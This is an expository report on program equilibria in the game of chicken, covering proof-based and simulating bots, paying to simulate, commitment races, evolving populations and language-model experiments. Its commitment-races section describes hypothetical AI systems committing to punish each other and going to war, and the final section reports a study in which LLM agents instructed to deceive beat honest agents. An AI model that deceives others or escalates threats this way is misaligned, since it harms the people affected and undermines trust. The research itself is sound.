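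If daring against a swerver paid 7 instead of 4, it would matter whether grounded programs shared a list. A player would gain 4 from an undetected dare and still lose only 2 from being punished, so grounded programs with separate lists could not keep both players swerving all the time. Two CliqueBots could, because CliqueBot always detects a change of program. Grounded programs with a shared list could too, or they could use the list to take turns daring, for an average payoff of 4 each.

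Cooper and colleagues also prove a limit for a wider class of programs, which they call "simulationist". These programs use each other's code only by running it, though they may do so in more elaborate ways. The proof assigns each program a random time step based on how deep its simulations go, and shows that a program can detect only deviations that begin at earlier steps than its own.

In the version with a payoff of 7, this limit rules out constant mutual swerving for all simulationist programs that meet a mild condition on halting. Suppose Row's program dares only from some late step onwards, and so with a small probability p. To make this unprofitable, Column's program must detect it with a probability of almost 2p. It can do so only at later steps, so it must reach those steps with a probability of almost 2p. The same argument applies if Column deviates from those steps onwards, so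 Row's program must reach still later steps with a probability of almost 4p. This is impossible, because a program cannot be more likely to reach a later step than an earlier one.

More elaborate programs do help in a trust game that Cooper and colleagues describe. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, who then has $6 and can keep it all or return $4. Player 2 submits a program that always returns the money. Player 1's program runs it twice, with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if it returns $4 both times. Player 2 would not gain by submitting a program that sometimes kept the money, because it would have to pass both checks. Grounded programs of the kind described above cannot produce this outcome.

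The double check avoids endless runs because player 2's program does not run any other program. Player 2 can submit such a program because player 1 is not tempted to deviate. In chicken, each player is tempted to dare if the other swerves, so each needs a program that responds to the other's. Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which equilibria simulationist programs can support without shared randomness.

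### Paying to simulate

Running an opponent's code takes time and money, and often only one side can do it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can simulate the other to learn their move before choosing their own, which lowers the simulating player's payoff by c. The other player does not know whether they have been simulated. A player who simulates always makes the best reply. In chicken, the option to simulate adds a row to the payoff table.

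| | Other player swerves | Other player dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Simulator dares** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Simulator pays to look** | 4 − c, 1 | 1 − c, 4 |

If someone subsidises simulation, so that c is negative, the player who can simulate always does so, and the other player dares, as in Brams's paradox of omniscience. The simulator then earns 1 plus the subsidy.

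Kovařík and colleagues list chicken among the games in which a subsidy removes both the equilibrium that favours the simulator and the one in which both players randomise. They say this can be bad, neutral or good for the simulator, depending on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached, because both players do worse in the randomised equilibrium than in either of the others. That ranking holds in some of the games they list but not in chicken, where the randomised equilibrium gives each player 2, more than the 1 that the yielding player gets in the other equilibria. Leaving aside the subsidy itself, the simulator in chicken can therefore only lose or stay the same.

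When c is positive, the two lopsided equilibria of the ordinary game survive, because looking gains nothing when the opponent's move is already certain. The randomised equilibrium survives only if c is at least 0.5, because looking at an opponent who dares half the time raises the simulator's expected payoff from 2 to 2.5. The gain from looking is largest at that frequency of daring, so the simulator never looks if c is above 0.5.

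When c is between 0 and 0.5, a different equilibrium replaces the randomised one. The simulator runs the other player's code a quarter of the time and otherwise dares, and the other player dares with probability c.

- The simulator earns 4(1 − c) by daring. Looking earns 4 − 3c before the cost and 4 − 4c after it, which is the same. Swerving earns 3 − 2c, which is less.
- The other player earns 4 by daring when the simulator looks, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1. Swerving always earns 1, since the simulator then dares whether or not they look.

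At c = 0.1, the simulator's average payoff is 3.6 and the other player's is 1, and they crash 7.5% of the time. Being able to simulate now helps the simulator, because the cost makes it credible that the simulator will often dare without simulating. As the cost changes, the simulator still simulates a quarter of the time, and only the other player's behaviour changes. Kovařík and colleagues prove that equilibria follow this pattern in general, except at a finite number of costs where they can change abruptly.

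Simulation is less favourable to the simulator when it is free. At c = 0, the equilibrium in which the simulator dares and the other player swerves still exists, but looking is never worse than daring and is better if the other player dares by mistake. If the simulator looks more than a quarter of the time, the other player does better by daring. Kovařík and colleagues find the same weakness in a game where the simulator earns 2 without simulation but only 1 once simulation is subsidised.

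These results depend on the rule that a player who looks must make the best reply. Kovařík and colleagues adopt it to exclude threats that a player would not want to carry out, and they acknowledge that it limits how widely the results apply. Grounded FairBot breaks this rule because it usually dares after a simulation in which the opponent dares. The player in their model also sees the exact move that the opponent is about to make, whereas a simulation gives grounded FairBot only a sample of what a randomising opponent might do.

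## Whether any program can guarantee not yielding

Grounded FairBot yields to DareBot whenever it acts without running DareBot's code. An author who wants to rule out yielding altogether needs a different program, but a guarantee could mean several things. The author might want a program that, whatever opponent it meets,

- never yields;
- neither yields nor crashes;
- always makes the opponent yield; or
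- always earns at least a certain payoff.

Some programs never yield, and some always earn at least 1, but no program does both. Every program yields or crashes against at least one opponent, and no program can make every opponent yield.

### Programs that never yield

At least three programs never yield. DareBot never swerves, CliqueBot swerves only against its own copy, and FairBot swerves only after proving that the opponent swerves too. Never yielding is the Chicken equivalent of what Barasz and colleagues call being "unexploitable" in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

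FairBot's guarantee requires its axioms to be true, not merely consistent. Barasz and colleagues mention a FairBot that uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. This system is consistent, and its FairBot still reaches mutual swerving with a FairBot that uses PA+1. But it yields to a program that swerves if PA proves that 0 = 1 and dares otherwise. That program dares, because PA has no such proof. The false axiom implies that the proof exists, so the FairBot concludes that its opponent will swerve and swerves itself.

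The guarantee also depends on which opponents the rules allow. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which swerves if it can prove that its opponent swerves against FairBot. FairBot looks for the same proof, so the two make the same move against every opponent. Yet JustBot yields to a program that swerves against FairBot's exact text and dares against everything else. No modal agent can exploit JustBot this way, because a modal agent cannot distinguish two programs that provably behave alike. JustBot therefore never yields if the rules allow only modal agents, but it can yield if they allow programs that compare texts.

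### Why every program must yield or crash

DareBot always dares, so a program that meets it must either swerve and yield or dare and crash. No program can therefore avoid both yielding and crashing against every opponent, and no program can make every opponent yield.

Banning DareBot would not change this. For any program p, someone can write an opponent that dares if it reads p's exact text and swerves otherwise, so p must also yield or crash against it. Barasz and colleagues use such an opponent to show that no program does best against every opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the same is true in chicken. If p is DareBot, it crashes and earns 0, while a DareBot with an added comment makes the opponent swerve and earns 4.

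### The payoff a program can guarantee

No program can guarantee more than 1, the minimax value, because no program earns more than that against DareBot. SwerveBot guarantees exactly 1 because it never dares and so never crashes. CautiousBot also guarantees exactly 1 if its proof system is sound, because it then dares only against opponents that swerve.

| | Ever yields? | Ever crashes? | Guaranteed payoff |
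|---|---|---|---|
| **DareBot** | No | Yes | 0 |
| **CliqueBot** | No | Yes | 0 |
| **FairBot** | No | Yes | 0 |
| **SwerveBot** | Yes | No | 1 |
| **CautiousBot** | Yes | No | 1 |
| **BoldBot** | Yes | Yes | 0 |

BoldBot has neither protection, because it yields to DareBot and crashes into its own copy.

### The price of safety

A program that guarantees a payoff of 1 must always swerve against DareBot, since any chance of daring would bring its average payoff below 1. By the bound on responsive programs, its author then earns exactly 1 in every equilibrium. An author can earn more than 1 only with a program that sometimes crashes into DareBot.

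A program can also randomise. Suppose it plays an agreed target against its copy and swerves with probability s against any program whose text differs. It averages s against an opponent that dares and 4 − s against one that swerves, so it guarantees its author an average of s. But the other author could average 4s by switching to DareBot, or 1 + 2s by switching to SwerveBot. In equilibrium the other author must get at least the larger of these, which limits how much the program's own author can get.

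| Guaranteed average (s) | Other author's minimum in equilibrium | Own author's maximum in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 |

An author can guarantee an average payoff of 0.75 and still hope for 3 in equilibrium, but raising the guarantee to 1 cuts the best equilibrium payoff to 1.

These guarantees are only averages. In a single game against DareBot, the program with s = 0.75 has a 75% chance of yielding and a 25% chance of crashing. Changing s makes one result more likely and the other less likely, but one of the two always happens.

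### Yielding only to programs that cannot be moved

A programmer might try to distinguish stubborn opponents from bluffing ones. The program would swerve against an opponent that dares against every program, and dare against one that could have responded differently. It would then avoid pointless crashes without giving way to every threat.

To tell in general whether an opponent is immovable, a program would have to work out how arbitrary code behaves. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Only some programs are immovable, so Rice's result applies.

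Rice's theorem covers programs that may run forever, but requiring programs to halt does not remove the difficulty. Take any computation M and write the following program:

1. Count the characters in the opponent's text.
2. Run M for that many steps.
3. Swerve if M has stopped, and otherwise dare.

This program always finishes. If M runs forever, the program dares against every opponent. If M stops, the program swerves against every opponent whose text is long enough, and an author can lengthen a text by adding comments. An algorithm that recognised immovable programs could therefore tell whether any given computation stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

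A simpler programming language might avoid the problem. Each program in Tennenholtz's loop-free language has only finitely many execution paths, and a checker could probably go through them all. But the checker would need a loop to do this for programs of any length, so no author could write it in that language.

In a richer language, the checker has to make mistakes in one direction or the other. If it swerves only when it can prove that the opponent is immovable, it crashes into immovable programs for which it finds no proof. If it accepts weaker evidence, other programs can pass as immovable. Suppose it runs the opponent against a hundred sample programs and swerves if the opponent dares every time. CliqueBot passes this test unless its own text is among the samples, and in that case adding a comment changes its text enough to pass. It earns 4 against the checker and still earns 3 against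 its own copy, whereas DareBot crashes against its own copy.

Even a perfect checker would not solve the author's problem. DareBot is immovable, so the checker would swerve against it, and the checker's author would earn 1 in every equilibrium. The other author may have submitted DareBot out of stubbornness, or because it beats programs that make exceptions for immovable opponents. The checker would need to tell these cases apart, but DareBot's code is the same in both.

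### Reasoning further than the opponent

A CautiousBot with more axioms beats one with fewer, but no set of axioms is the largest, and every CautiousBot yields to DareBot. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* shows a similar result for other proof-based programs in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two moves match and the other wins if they differ. For any finite set of modal agents, some other modal agent beats them all.

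The winning program works through the ranks used to settle matches between modal agents. At each rank, it makes the move that beats the opponent's move at the rank below. Every modal agent's move eventually stops changing, so the program ends up with the winning reply. To be a modal agent itself, the program must stop adjusting after a fixed number of ranks, but its author can make that number large enough to beat any finite set of opponents. So matching pennies between modal agents that do not randomise has no equilibrium, even if their authors choose among them at random.

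In chicken, the same construction gives a program that plays the best reply to every modal agent on a finite list. It earns 4 against those that end up swerving. If DareBot is on the list, the program swerves against it and the bound on responsive programs applies. An opponent not on the list may still be changing its move after the program has stopped adjusting.

Limited foresight can also make unyielding programs crash into each other. Barasz and colleagues define a family of programs called WaitFairBot, which dare at the early ranks and only later start checking whether the opponent swerves. FairBot dares from rank 1 onwards because WaitFairBot dared at rank 0. When WaitFairBot starts checking, it finds that FairBot dares, and the two crash. Barasz and colleagues also claim, giving only an outline of the proof, that any modal agent that dares against DareBot fails to reach mutual swerving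 with a WaitFairBot that waits long enough.

### Submitting first

An author can secure a payoff of 4 if the rules let the other author see the program before writing a reply. Suppose the first author submits a program and can no longer change it. The second author reads it and then submits whichever program earns the most against it.

| First author's program | A best reply | First author earns | Second author earns |
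|---|---|---|---|
| DareBot | SwerveBot | 4 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | CliqueBot | 3 | 3 |
| FairBot | SwerveBot | 3 | 3 |
| SwerveBot | DareBot | 1 | 4 |
| CautiousBot | DareBot | 1 | 4 |

Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites a result by von Stengel and Zamir that, in a two-player game, a leader who can commit to a randomised strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In chicken, the leader's best equilibrium payoff is 4, which is also the highest payoff in the table, so the leader gets a payoff of exactly 4.

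Kovařík and colleagues distinguish such games from program games. When one author submits first, the order of submission matters more than what the programs can read. DareBot reads nothing, yet in Chicken it earns the first author more than CliqueBot or FairBot would. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, submitting DareBot first earns only 1, because the best reply is to defect too, whereas submitting FairBot first still earns 3.

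The second author cannot deter DareBot by submitting a program that punishes it, because DareBot's author has already chosen it. Punishing DareBot would only lower the second author's payoff from 1 to 0. The threat would have worked if the first author had seen it before choosing DareBot, but then the punishing program would have come first.

Bastianello and Ismail point out that Schelling's discussion of commitment in bargaining does not make entirely clear whether the players act in sequence or at the same time. In chicken, the timing can change DareBot's payoff from 4 to 0. According to *The Commitment Races problem*, the driver who throws out the steering wheel first wins if both drivers care only about the consequences of their actions. This works only if the other driver sees it happen while still able to swerve.

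The other author must also understand the program. DareBot is one line long, so anyone can see that it always dares. A long program that always dares may be useless as a commitment if the other author cannot work out what it does.

A reliable prediction can take the place of seeing the program. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game in which a person and a powerful predictor each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person reasons that the predictor will foresee a 9 and write 1, so writing 9 is safe. The person acts like a program author who submits first, even though neither player has seen the other's number.

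The first author's payoff of 4 also depends on the second author's choice. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) concludes that a player who convincingly commits to daring will always win at chicken against a rational opponent. A second author who prefers 1 to 0 will swerve, but one who would rather crash than give way can submit a second DareBot, and both authors then earn 0.

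## Choosing a program without knowing the opponent's

When both authors submit at the same time, neither knows which program the other has chosen, and they could aim for many different equilibria. DareBot is in equilibrium with any program that yields to it, CliqueBot with its own copy, and FairBot with any other FairBot. Suppose Row's author submits DareBot, hoping to meet CautiousBot, and Column's author submits FairBot, hoping to meet another FairBot. The two programs belong to different equilibria, and they crash.

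### Rival cliques

Even authors who agree that CliqueBot is the right program may submit different versions of it. If there are n versions, nothing makes one stand out, and each author picks one at random, their programs match with probability 1/n and each author earns 3/n on average. SwerveBot earns 1 against every version, so CliqueBot is better with two versions, the programs do equally well with three, and SwerveBot is better with four or more. In general, against an opponent who submits some version of CliqueBot, submitting a CliqueBot is better than submitting SwerveBot only if the chance of a match is above one third.

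Choosing a version is an easier problem than chicken itself, because the authors do not care which version they use as long as they both use the same one. It is like choosing which side of the road to drive on. A single message from one author to the other solves it, since an author who receives the text of the other's CliqueBot can do no better than submit that text. A message announcing DareBot would work the same way, but both authors would want to be the one who sends it.

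Without communicating, the authors have to guess which version of CliqueBot the other finds most obvious, and this favours simple tests. A CliqueBot could use any number of looser tests, but each one adds details on which two authors may differ. Most people would probably think first of comparing the texts character by character.

### Breaking ties by comparing code

Two identical programs that do not randomise make the same move, which is a handicap when the best outcome needs different moves. People have discussed online a game in which a player gets 2 for one move and 1 for the other, but only if the two players choose differently. One suggestion was to use the programs' texts to decide who gets the better move. The chicken version, called HashBot here, uses a hash function, which turns a text into a number that changes unpredictably with any change to the text.

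1. Compute the hash of its own text and the hash of the opponent's.
2. If the sum of the two is odd, dare if its own hash is the higher one, and otherwise swerve.
3. If the sum is even, dare if its own hash is the lower one, and otherwise swerve.

Each author also adds a random comment, so that the two texts differ.

Two HashBots always make opposite moves, so they never crash, and each author is equally likely to get 4 or 1, for an average of 2.5. No program averages more against HashBot, because even an opponent that works out HashBot's move can do no better than play the opposite one. The rule about odd and even sums keeps the chances equal. If the higher hash always dared, an author could try different comments until one produced a very high hash. Under the actual rule, the higher hash wins only if the sum is odd, which an author cannot predict without seeing the other's comment.

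With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, two HashBots average 2.5 each, less than the 3 that two FairBots each earn, so authors would do better if both chose FairBot. HashBot becomes useful if the payoff for daring against a swerver is 7, because two HashBots then average 4. In hawk-dove the choice makes no difference, since two animals average V/2 each whether they share a resource worth V or toss a coin for it.

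HashBot also brings back the problem of rival versions. Another suggested rule looks up a digit of π at the position given by the sum of the hashes. If one author uses this rule and the other uses HashBot's, their programs' moves are unrelated, and the authors do no better than by tossing coins in ordinary chicken.

Another proposal combines tie-breaking with cliques. Each author tosses a coin and submits version 0 or version 1 of a program. When two of these programs meet, they recognise each other and use their labels and the players' positions to decide who dares. They dare against every other program. This is a small joint lottery of the kind Kalai and colleagues describe, and neither author can bias it. Against DareBot, however, such a program always crashes, while HashBot swerves half the time.

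### Different programs that swerve together

Authors who aim for mutual swerving can avoid the problem of rival versions by choosing a program that does not compare texts, because several such programs also cooperate with one another. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld examines four of them in the Prisoner's Dilemma: FairBot, grounded FairBot, PrudentBot and CIMCIC. CIMCIC, which comes from Critch and colleagues, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". CliqueBot cooperates with none of the four, but Oesterheld shows that any two of them cooperate with each other, subject to one condition on PrudentBot.

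FairBot searches for proofs and grounded FairBot runs code, so they seem an unlikely match.

1. If there is a proof that grounded FairBot swerves against FairBot, then FairBot swerves.
2. If FairBot swerves, grounded FairBot swerves too, both when it runs FairBot's code and when it does not.
3. Together, these say that if there is a proof that grounded FairBot swerves, then it does swerve. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists, and both programs swerve.

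The argument for CIMCIC is shorter because it doesn't need Löb's theorem. Grounded FairBot either copies its opponent's move or swerves outright, so CIMCIC can prove "if I swerve, my opponent swerves" directly from Grounded FairBot's code.

These arguments don't rely on payoffs, so the programs make the same moves in chicken. Whether each pair is an equilibrium does depend on the payoffs. FairBot, CIMCIC and PrudentBot never yield unilaterally, so no opponent earns more than 3 from them in either game. Grounded FairBot, however, swerves with probability e without reading its opponent's code. For an equilibrium, e can be as high as two thirds in the Prisoner's Dilemma that Oesterheld uses, but no higher than one half in chicken.

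The condition on PrudentBot matters more in chicken too. To allow for opponents that randomise, Oesterheld has PrudentBot require a proof that its opponent defects against an unconditional defector with at least some probability θ. Grounded FairBot does so with probability 1 − e, so it fails the test if θ is higher than that. With e = 0.1 and θ = 0.95, PrudentBot always dares, and they crash the 90% of the time that grounded FairBot copies it. Both authors wanted mutual swerving, but because θ is slightly too high they lose nearly all of its payoff, with PrudentBot's author averaging 0.4 and grounded FairBot's 0.1.

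With a sensible threshold, an author who wants mutual swerving can pick any of the four programs without guessing which one the other author prefers. The author must still choose between these four and other programs, such as SwerveBot. If the other author submits DareBot with probability d and FairBot otherwise, FairBot averages 3 − 3d against them and SwerveBot averages 3 − 2d. Once the other author's choice is settled, FairBot's threat to dare against DareBot can only lower its author's payoff. The threat can help only by changing what the other author submits.

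### An agreement with a measured fallback

FairBot's threat has a serious drawback, since FairBot always crashes into DareBot. A two-stage program for open-source chicken, proposed in the discussion of Martín Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), uses a smaller threat that is barely large enough to deter DareBot.

1. It tries to agree with the opponent on the outcome that is best for the two authors together. The proposal calls this a logical handshake, in which each program establishes from the other's code that both will keep to the agreement. It works only if the two programs have compatible ideas of what is best.
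2. If there is no agreement, the program holds the other author to slightly less than they would have received under its own idea of the best outcome. Within that limit, it earns as much as it can.

The systems must have compatible ways of ranking outcomes by collective welfare, which the online post *Social Choice Theory and Logical Handshakes* calls their social choice theories.

If the program treats mutual swerving as the best outcome, it must keep DareBot's average payoff a little below 3. To do that, it has to dare against DareBot a little more than a quarter of the time, say three times in ten.

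| Response to DareBot | Author's average | DareBot's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 1 | 4 |
| Dare three times in ten | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Always dare | 0 | 0 |

Against DareBot, the measured threat gets 0.3 less than swerving would. If it dared with probability exactly one quarter, it would get 0.25 less. Whether the threat is worthwhile depends on why people submit DareBot. Some authors would submit it whatever they expected to meet, and the threat loses 0.3 against them. Others submit it because they expect the opponent to yield, and would switch to a program that swerves if they expected resistance. Each author who switches raises the payoff from 1 to 3. The measured threat therefore does at least as well as swerving if it deters at least three authors for every twenty it fails to deter. FairBot, which gets 1 less than swerving would against DareBot, has to deter one for every two.

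The handshake fails if the programs' authors disagree about what is fair. Suppose Row's author considers 3 each fair, while Column's author thinks Column should get 3.5 and Row 2. Row's program again dares with probability 0.3. To keep Row below 2, Column's program has to dare with probability slightly above one half, say 0.55. The two programs then crash 16.5% of the time, and Row averages 1.87 and Column 2.62. Each player would have earned more by accepting the other's idea of fairness, 2 for Row and 3 for Column.

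Each author therefore has a reason to give way, as the proposal is designed to ensure, but would prefer that the other did, so they are again in a contest over who backs down, with much less at stake. If each author thinks they deserve 3.5, both programs dare slightly more than half the time and each author averages slightly less than 2, about as much as in the coin-tossing equilibrium of the ordinary game. Two CliqueBots with the same disagreement would crash every time and earn nothing.

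The proposal's general recipe is to design a way of making decisions in which learning something never makes the player worse off. A player who swerves on learning that the opponent will dare would be better off not learning it, but the same information does not harm a player who keeps to the measured threat. The proposal adds that a program reading DareBot's code may not be in a real match. The other author may only be working out what would happen if they submitted DareBot, and a program that dares in this imagined match can deter them from submitting it.

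Soto objects that only a completely "updateless" player can never be harmed by information. Such a player decides at the outset whether each action should depend on each piece of information, and never revises that decision. This policy is the best one according to the player's initial beliefs, but those beliefs leave things out, especially when the outcome depends on other reasoning agents. According to the essay, there is a range of positions between committing to everything at once and responding to everything one learns, and moving toward either end gives up some of the benefits of the other.

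In the program game, the objection applies to the number 0.3, which rests on a guess about how many authors the threat will deter. If nearly everyone who submits DareBot would have done so anyway, the guess is wrong, and the program will go on crashing three times in ten because its author can no longer change it. Soto allows that some procedures may be safe for practical purposes, given what we already know about cooperation, and the measured threat seems to be one of them. It doesn't protect against every error, but an author who misjudges the opponents loses 0.3 instead of 1.

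### Commitment races

An author who has to guess the opponent's program may be tempted to commit without guessing. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo calls agents that choose entirely by expected consequences both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Each such agent wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to, because afterwards it would adapt to them.

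Submitting simultaneously does not end the race, because each author can think about what the other will submit without seeing it. An author who concludes that the other will submit DareBot, and cares only about the consequences, will submit a program that yields. The advantage therefore goes to the author who settles on DareBot before thinking it through. If both do this, the programs crash. Kokotajlo compares the situation to one in which everybody gains if everybody thinks for longer, but each gains individually by stopping sooner. He is not certain that the problem is large.

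Thinking for a while before committing does not guarantee a good result either. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies, but define bullying differently. One treats any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. That solution maximises the product of the two players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. The other system uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the largest gain that player could hope for. Both solutions are standard definitions of a fair compromise, but the two systems go to war when they meet years later.

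In this report's payoff table, both solutions give each player 3, because both treat identical players alike. Suppose instead that Row gets 6 for daring against a swerver while Column still gets 4, and that each player gets the minimax value of 1 without an agreement. Column then always swerves and Row sometimes dares under both solutions, but they differ in how often Row dares.

| | Row dares | Row's average | Column's average |
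|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 16.7% of the time | 3.50 | 2.67 |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | 21.1% of the time | 3.63 | 2.58 |

The two definitions of fairness differ by 0.13 in Row's payoff and 0.09 in Column's. If the two authors choose different definitions, and each writes a program that dares against any program using the other definition, both get 0.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post from April 2025, argues that such races need not end badly. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities. According to the post, an agent need not hurry, because it only has to commit by the time it reads the other's commitment, and it can put off reading until it has finished thinking. Both sides then commit without seeing the other's choice, as in the program game, and the remaining task is to keep a small disagreement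 from causing a large loss.

The post's solution is a graded punishment. Two players each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other gets above 49%, plus another 0.5% for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. The first rule cuts both players from 50% to 49%. Both are now short of 51%, so each destroys more of the other's share, which widens both shortfalls, and the process settles at 47% each. The loss is proportional to how far their combined demands exceed the whole pie. If both had demanded 55%, each would have ended up with 35%.

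The second rule deters greed. Without it, a player could demand 70% at no risk. If the other player demanded only 30%, the greedy player would get 70%, and if the other demanded 51%, the greedy player would still get 49%, as much as a modest demand would have brought. The measured threat in chicken works on the same principle, but uses a probability of daring instead of a share of the pie.

Within days of posting, the writer lowered their confidence in the argument to 75% and then reported a flaw that might be fatal. Suppose an author submits DareBot without considering how other programs would respond. Punishing that DareBot deters nobody, so a program gains by making an exception and yielding to it. The exception applies only to authors who did not take it into account, but if many programs contain it, those authors earn 4 by submitting DareBot, which gives the advantage to authors who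 don't think ahead. The writer still believes that graded punishment would keep a small disagreement small.

A commenter on the post gives the best answer to this, which is that refusing to yield is aimed at the earlier decision to submit DareBot, not at the program itself. If opponents yielded to every DareBot of innocent origin, calculating authors would disguise theirs as innocent, and opponents would learn to suspect them all. In the program game they wouldn't need a disguise, because the code is the same in both cases.

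### A population of programs

Authors may also learn from experience which programs do well. Suppose many programs meet in random pairs, and successful programs become more common. In the standard model, replicator dynamics, a program's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its average payoff minus the population's average payoff.

Take a population of DareBots, CautiousBots and FairBots, with shares d, c and f, and with the payoffs from the matches between programs that can search for proofs of any length. Their averages are

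- DareBot: 4c
- CautiousBot: d + 3c + f, which equals 1 + 2c
- FairBot: 4c + 3f

Without FairBot, DareBot and CautiousBot do equally well when 4c = 1 + 2c, where c is CautiousBot's share of the population. This happens when each makes up half the population, and both then average 2. If CautiousBot's share rises above half, DareBot earns more and its share grows until the two are even again, and the reverse happens if CautiousBot's share falls below half. The population therefore settles at an even split, which matches the odds of daring or swerving when two players of ordinary chicken each toss a coin.

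A single FairBot in this population also averages 2, because it dares against both of the other programs, just as DareBot does. But when two FairBots meet, they both swerve and earn 3 each, whereas two DareBots crash. FairBot therefore earns more than DareBot whenever there are other FairBots to meet, and its advantage grows as FairBots become more common.

| Shares of DareBot, CautiousBot, FairBot | DareBot earns | CautiousBot earns | FairBot earns |
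|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 30%, 30%, 40% | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Once FairBots make up more than a third of the population, they earn more than DareBots and CautiousBots, however the rest is divided. When nearly all the programs are FairBots, a new DareBot earns 0 and a new CautiousBot earns 1, so neither can return. The exact shares depend on the payoffs, but in any game of chicken FairBot invades the mixture of DareBot and CautiousBot and then resists both.

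Which program takes over depends on whether FairBot dares against CautiousBot, an unsolved question when both programs have the same limit on proof length. If both swerve, CautiousBot earns as much as FairBot against FairBots and CautiousBots, and 1 more against DareBot. FairBot would then average 1.5 in the half-and-half population and could not spread.

FairBot also can't keep SwerveBots out of a population. The two programs earn 3 against each other and against their own copies, so SwerveBots can gradually become common among FairBots. Once SwerveBots make up more than two thirds of the population, a newcomer earns more than 3 with CautiousBot, and above three quarters it earns more than 3 with DareBot as well. The population therefore stays peaceful only while enough of its members would crash rather than give way. PrudentBot would keep SwerveBots out, because it dares against them and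 leaves them with 1.

### Experiments with evolving populations

Duclaux and colleagues ran replicator dynamics on a larger set of eight programs, including FairBot and the unconditional cooperator and defector, playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They drew 1,000 starting populations at random and followed each until it settled. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation, although universal defection is also an equilibrium. FairBot was present at the end of every run, and in 955 of them it shared the population with the unconditional cooperator and TitForTatBot, a program that makes the move its opponent makes against an unconditional cooperator.

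Like the SwerveBots above, cooperators that never punish depend on FairBot for protection. Duclaux and colleagues find that in every fully cooperative equilibrium of their set of programs, each author submits FairBot with probability at least one ninth. With chicken's payoffs and the same outcomes, the minimum is one twelfth. For example, if an author submits SwerveBot with probability two thirds, TitForTatBot with probability one quarter and FairBot with probability one twelfth, no program in the set earns more than 3 against this mixture.

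The level of cooperation depends on which programs are included. When the researchers added two "troll" programs, one of which cooperates with everybody except FairBot, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell from 100% to 97.5%. Some of the rest were still defecting after an extremely long time. FairBot has trouble recovering from small numbers in such a population because the defector profits from the troll and FairBot does not. With the original eight programs, the share reaching full cooperation was 95.9% if the unsettled questions about proof length have the opposite answer to the one the researchers assumed.

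They also varied how much information the programs had about each other. Each program received a signal about its opponent and cooperated if it was confident enough that it would have cooperated with the opponent's actual program. Transparency is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent that the signal removes. When programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, and every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. Programs that required only 50% confidence needed a transparency of 0.14 with signals about behaviour, or 0.07 with signals about the code's structure. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

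These thresholds cannot be assumed to hold for chicken. Below them, populations in the Prisoner's Dilemma mostly settle on everyone defecting, which gives each program the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever its opponent does. A population playing chicken cannot settle on everyone daring, because a program that swerved would earn 1 instead of 0.

### Experiments with language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had large language models rather than people read and write the programs. They first tested whether the models could understand other people's code. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public collection and asked each model whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct when the researchers removed comments and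 descriptive program names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that randomise.

An error rate of 12% would matter in chicken, though less than one might expect. Suppose two programs each consult a reader and dare if it judges that the opponent will not swerve. If each reader misjudges a willing partner 12% of the time, independently of the other, the programs crash in about 1.4% of matches and their authors average 2.85. If the reader also mistakes DareBot for a willing partner 12% of the time, DareBot averages 0.48. Occasional misreading does less harm than a rule that fails whenever two authors write the same program differently.

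In the main experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had pairs of agents write Python programs to play against each other. All of the agents ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model. The programs played ten rounds of a game, then the agents saw each other's code and wrote new programs. This cycle ran ten times in all, and the researchers repeated the whole process ten times for each pairing. They told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive where it helped.

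The honest agents lost a moderate amount to the other two groups. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first of the ten stages and much less later. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved to simple programs that treat the opponent as it treats them. When the researchers fed the average payoffs into replicator dynamics, populations of honest agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, the agents that simply maximised their payoff always took over.

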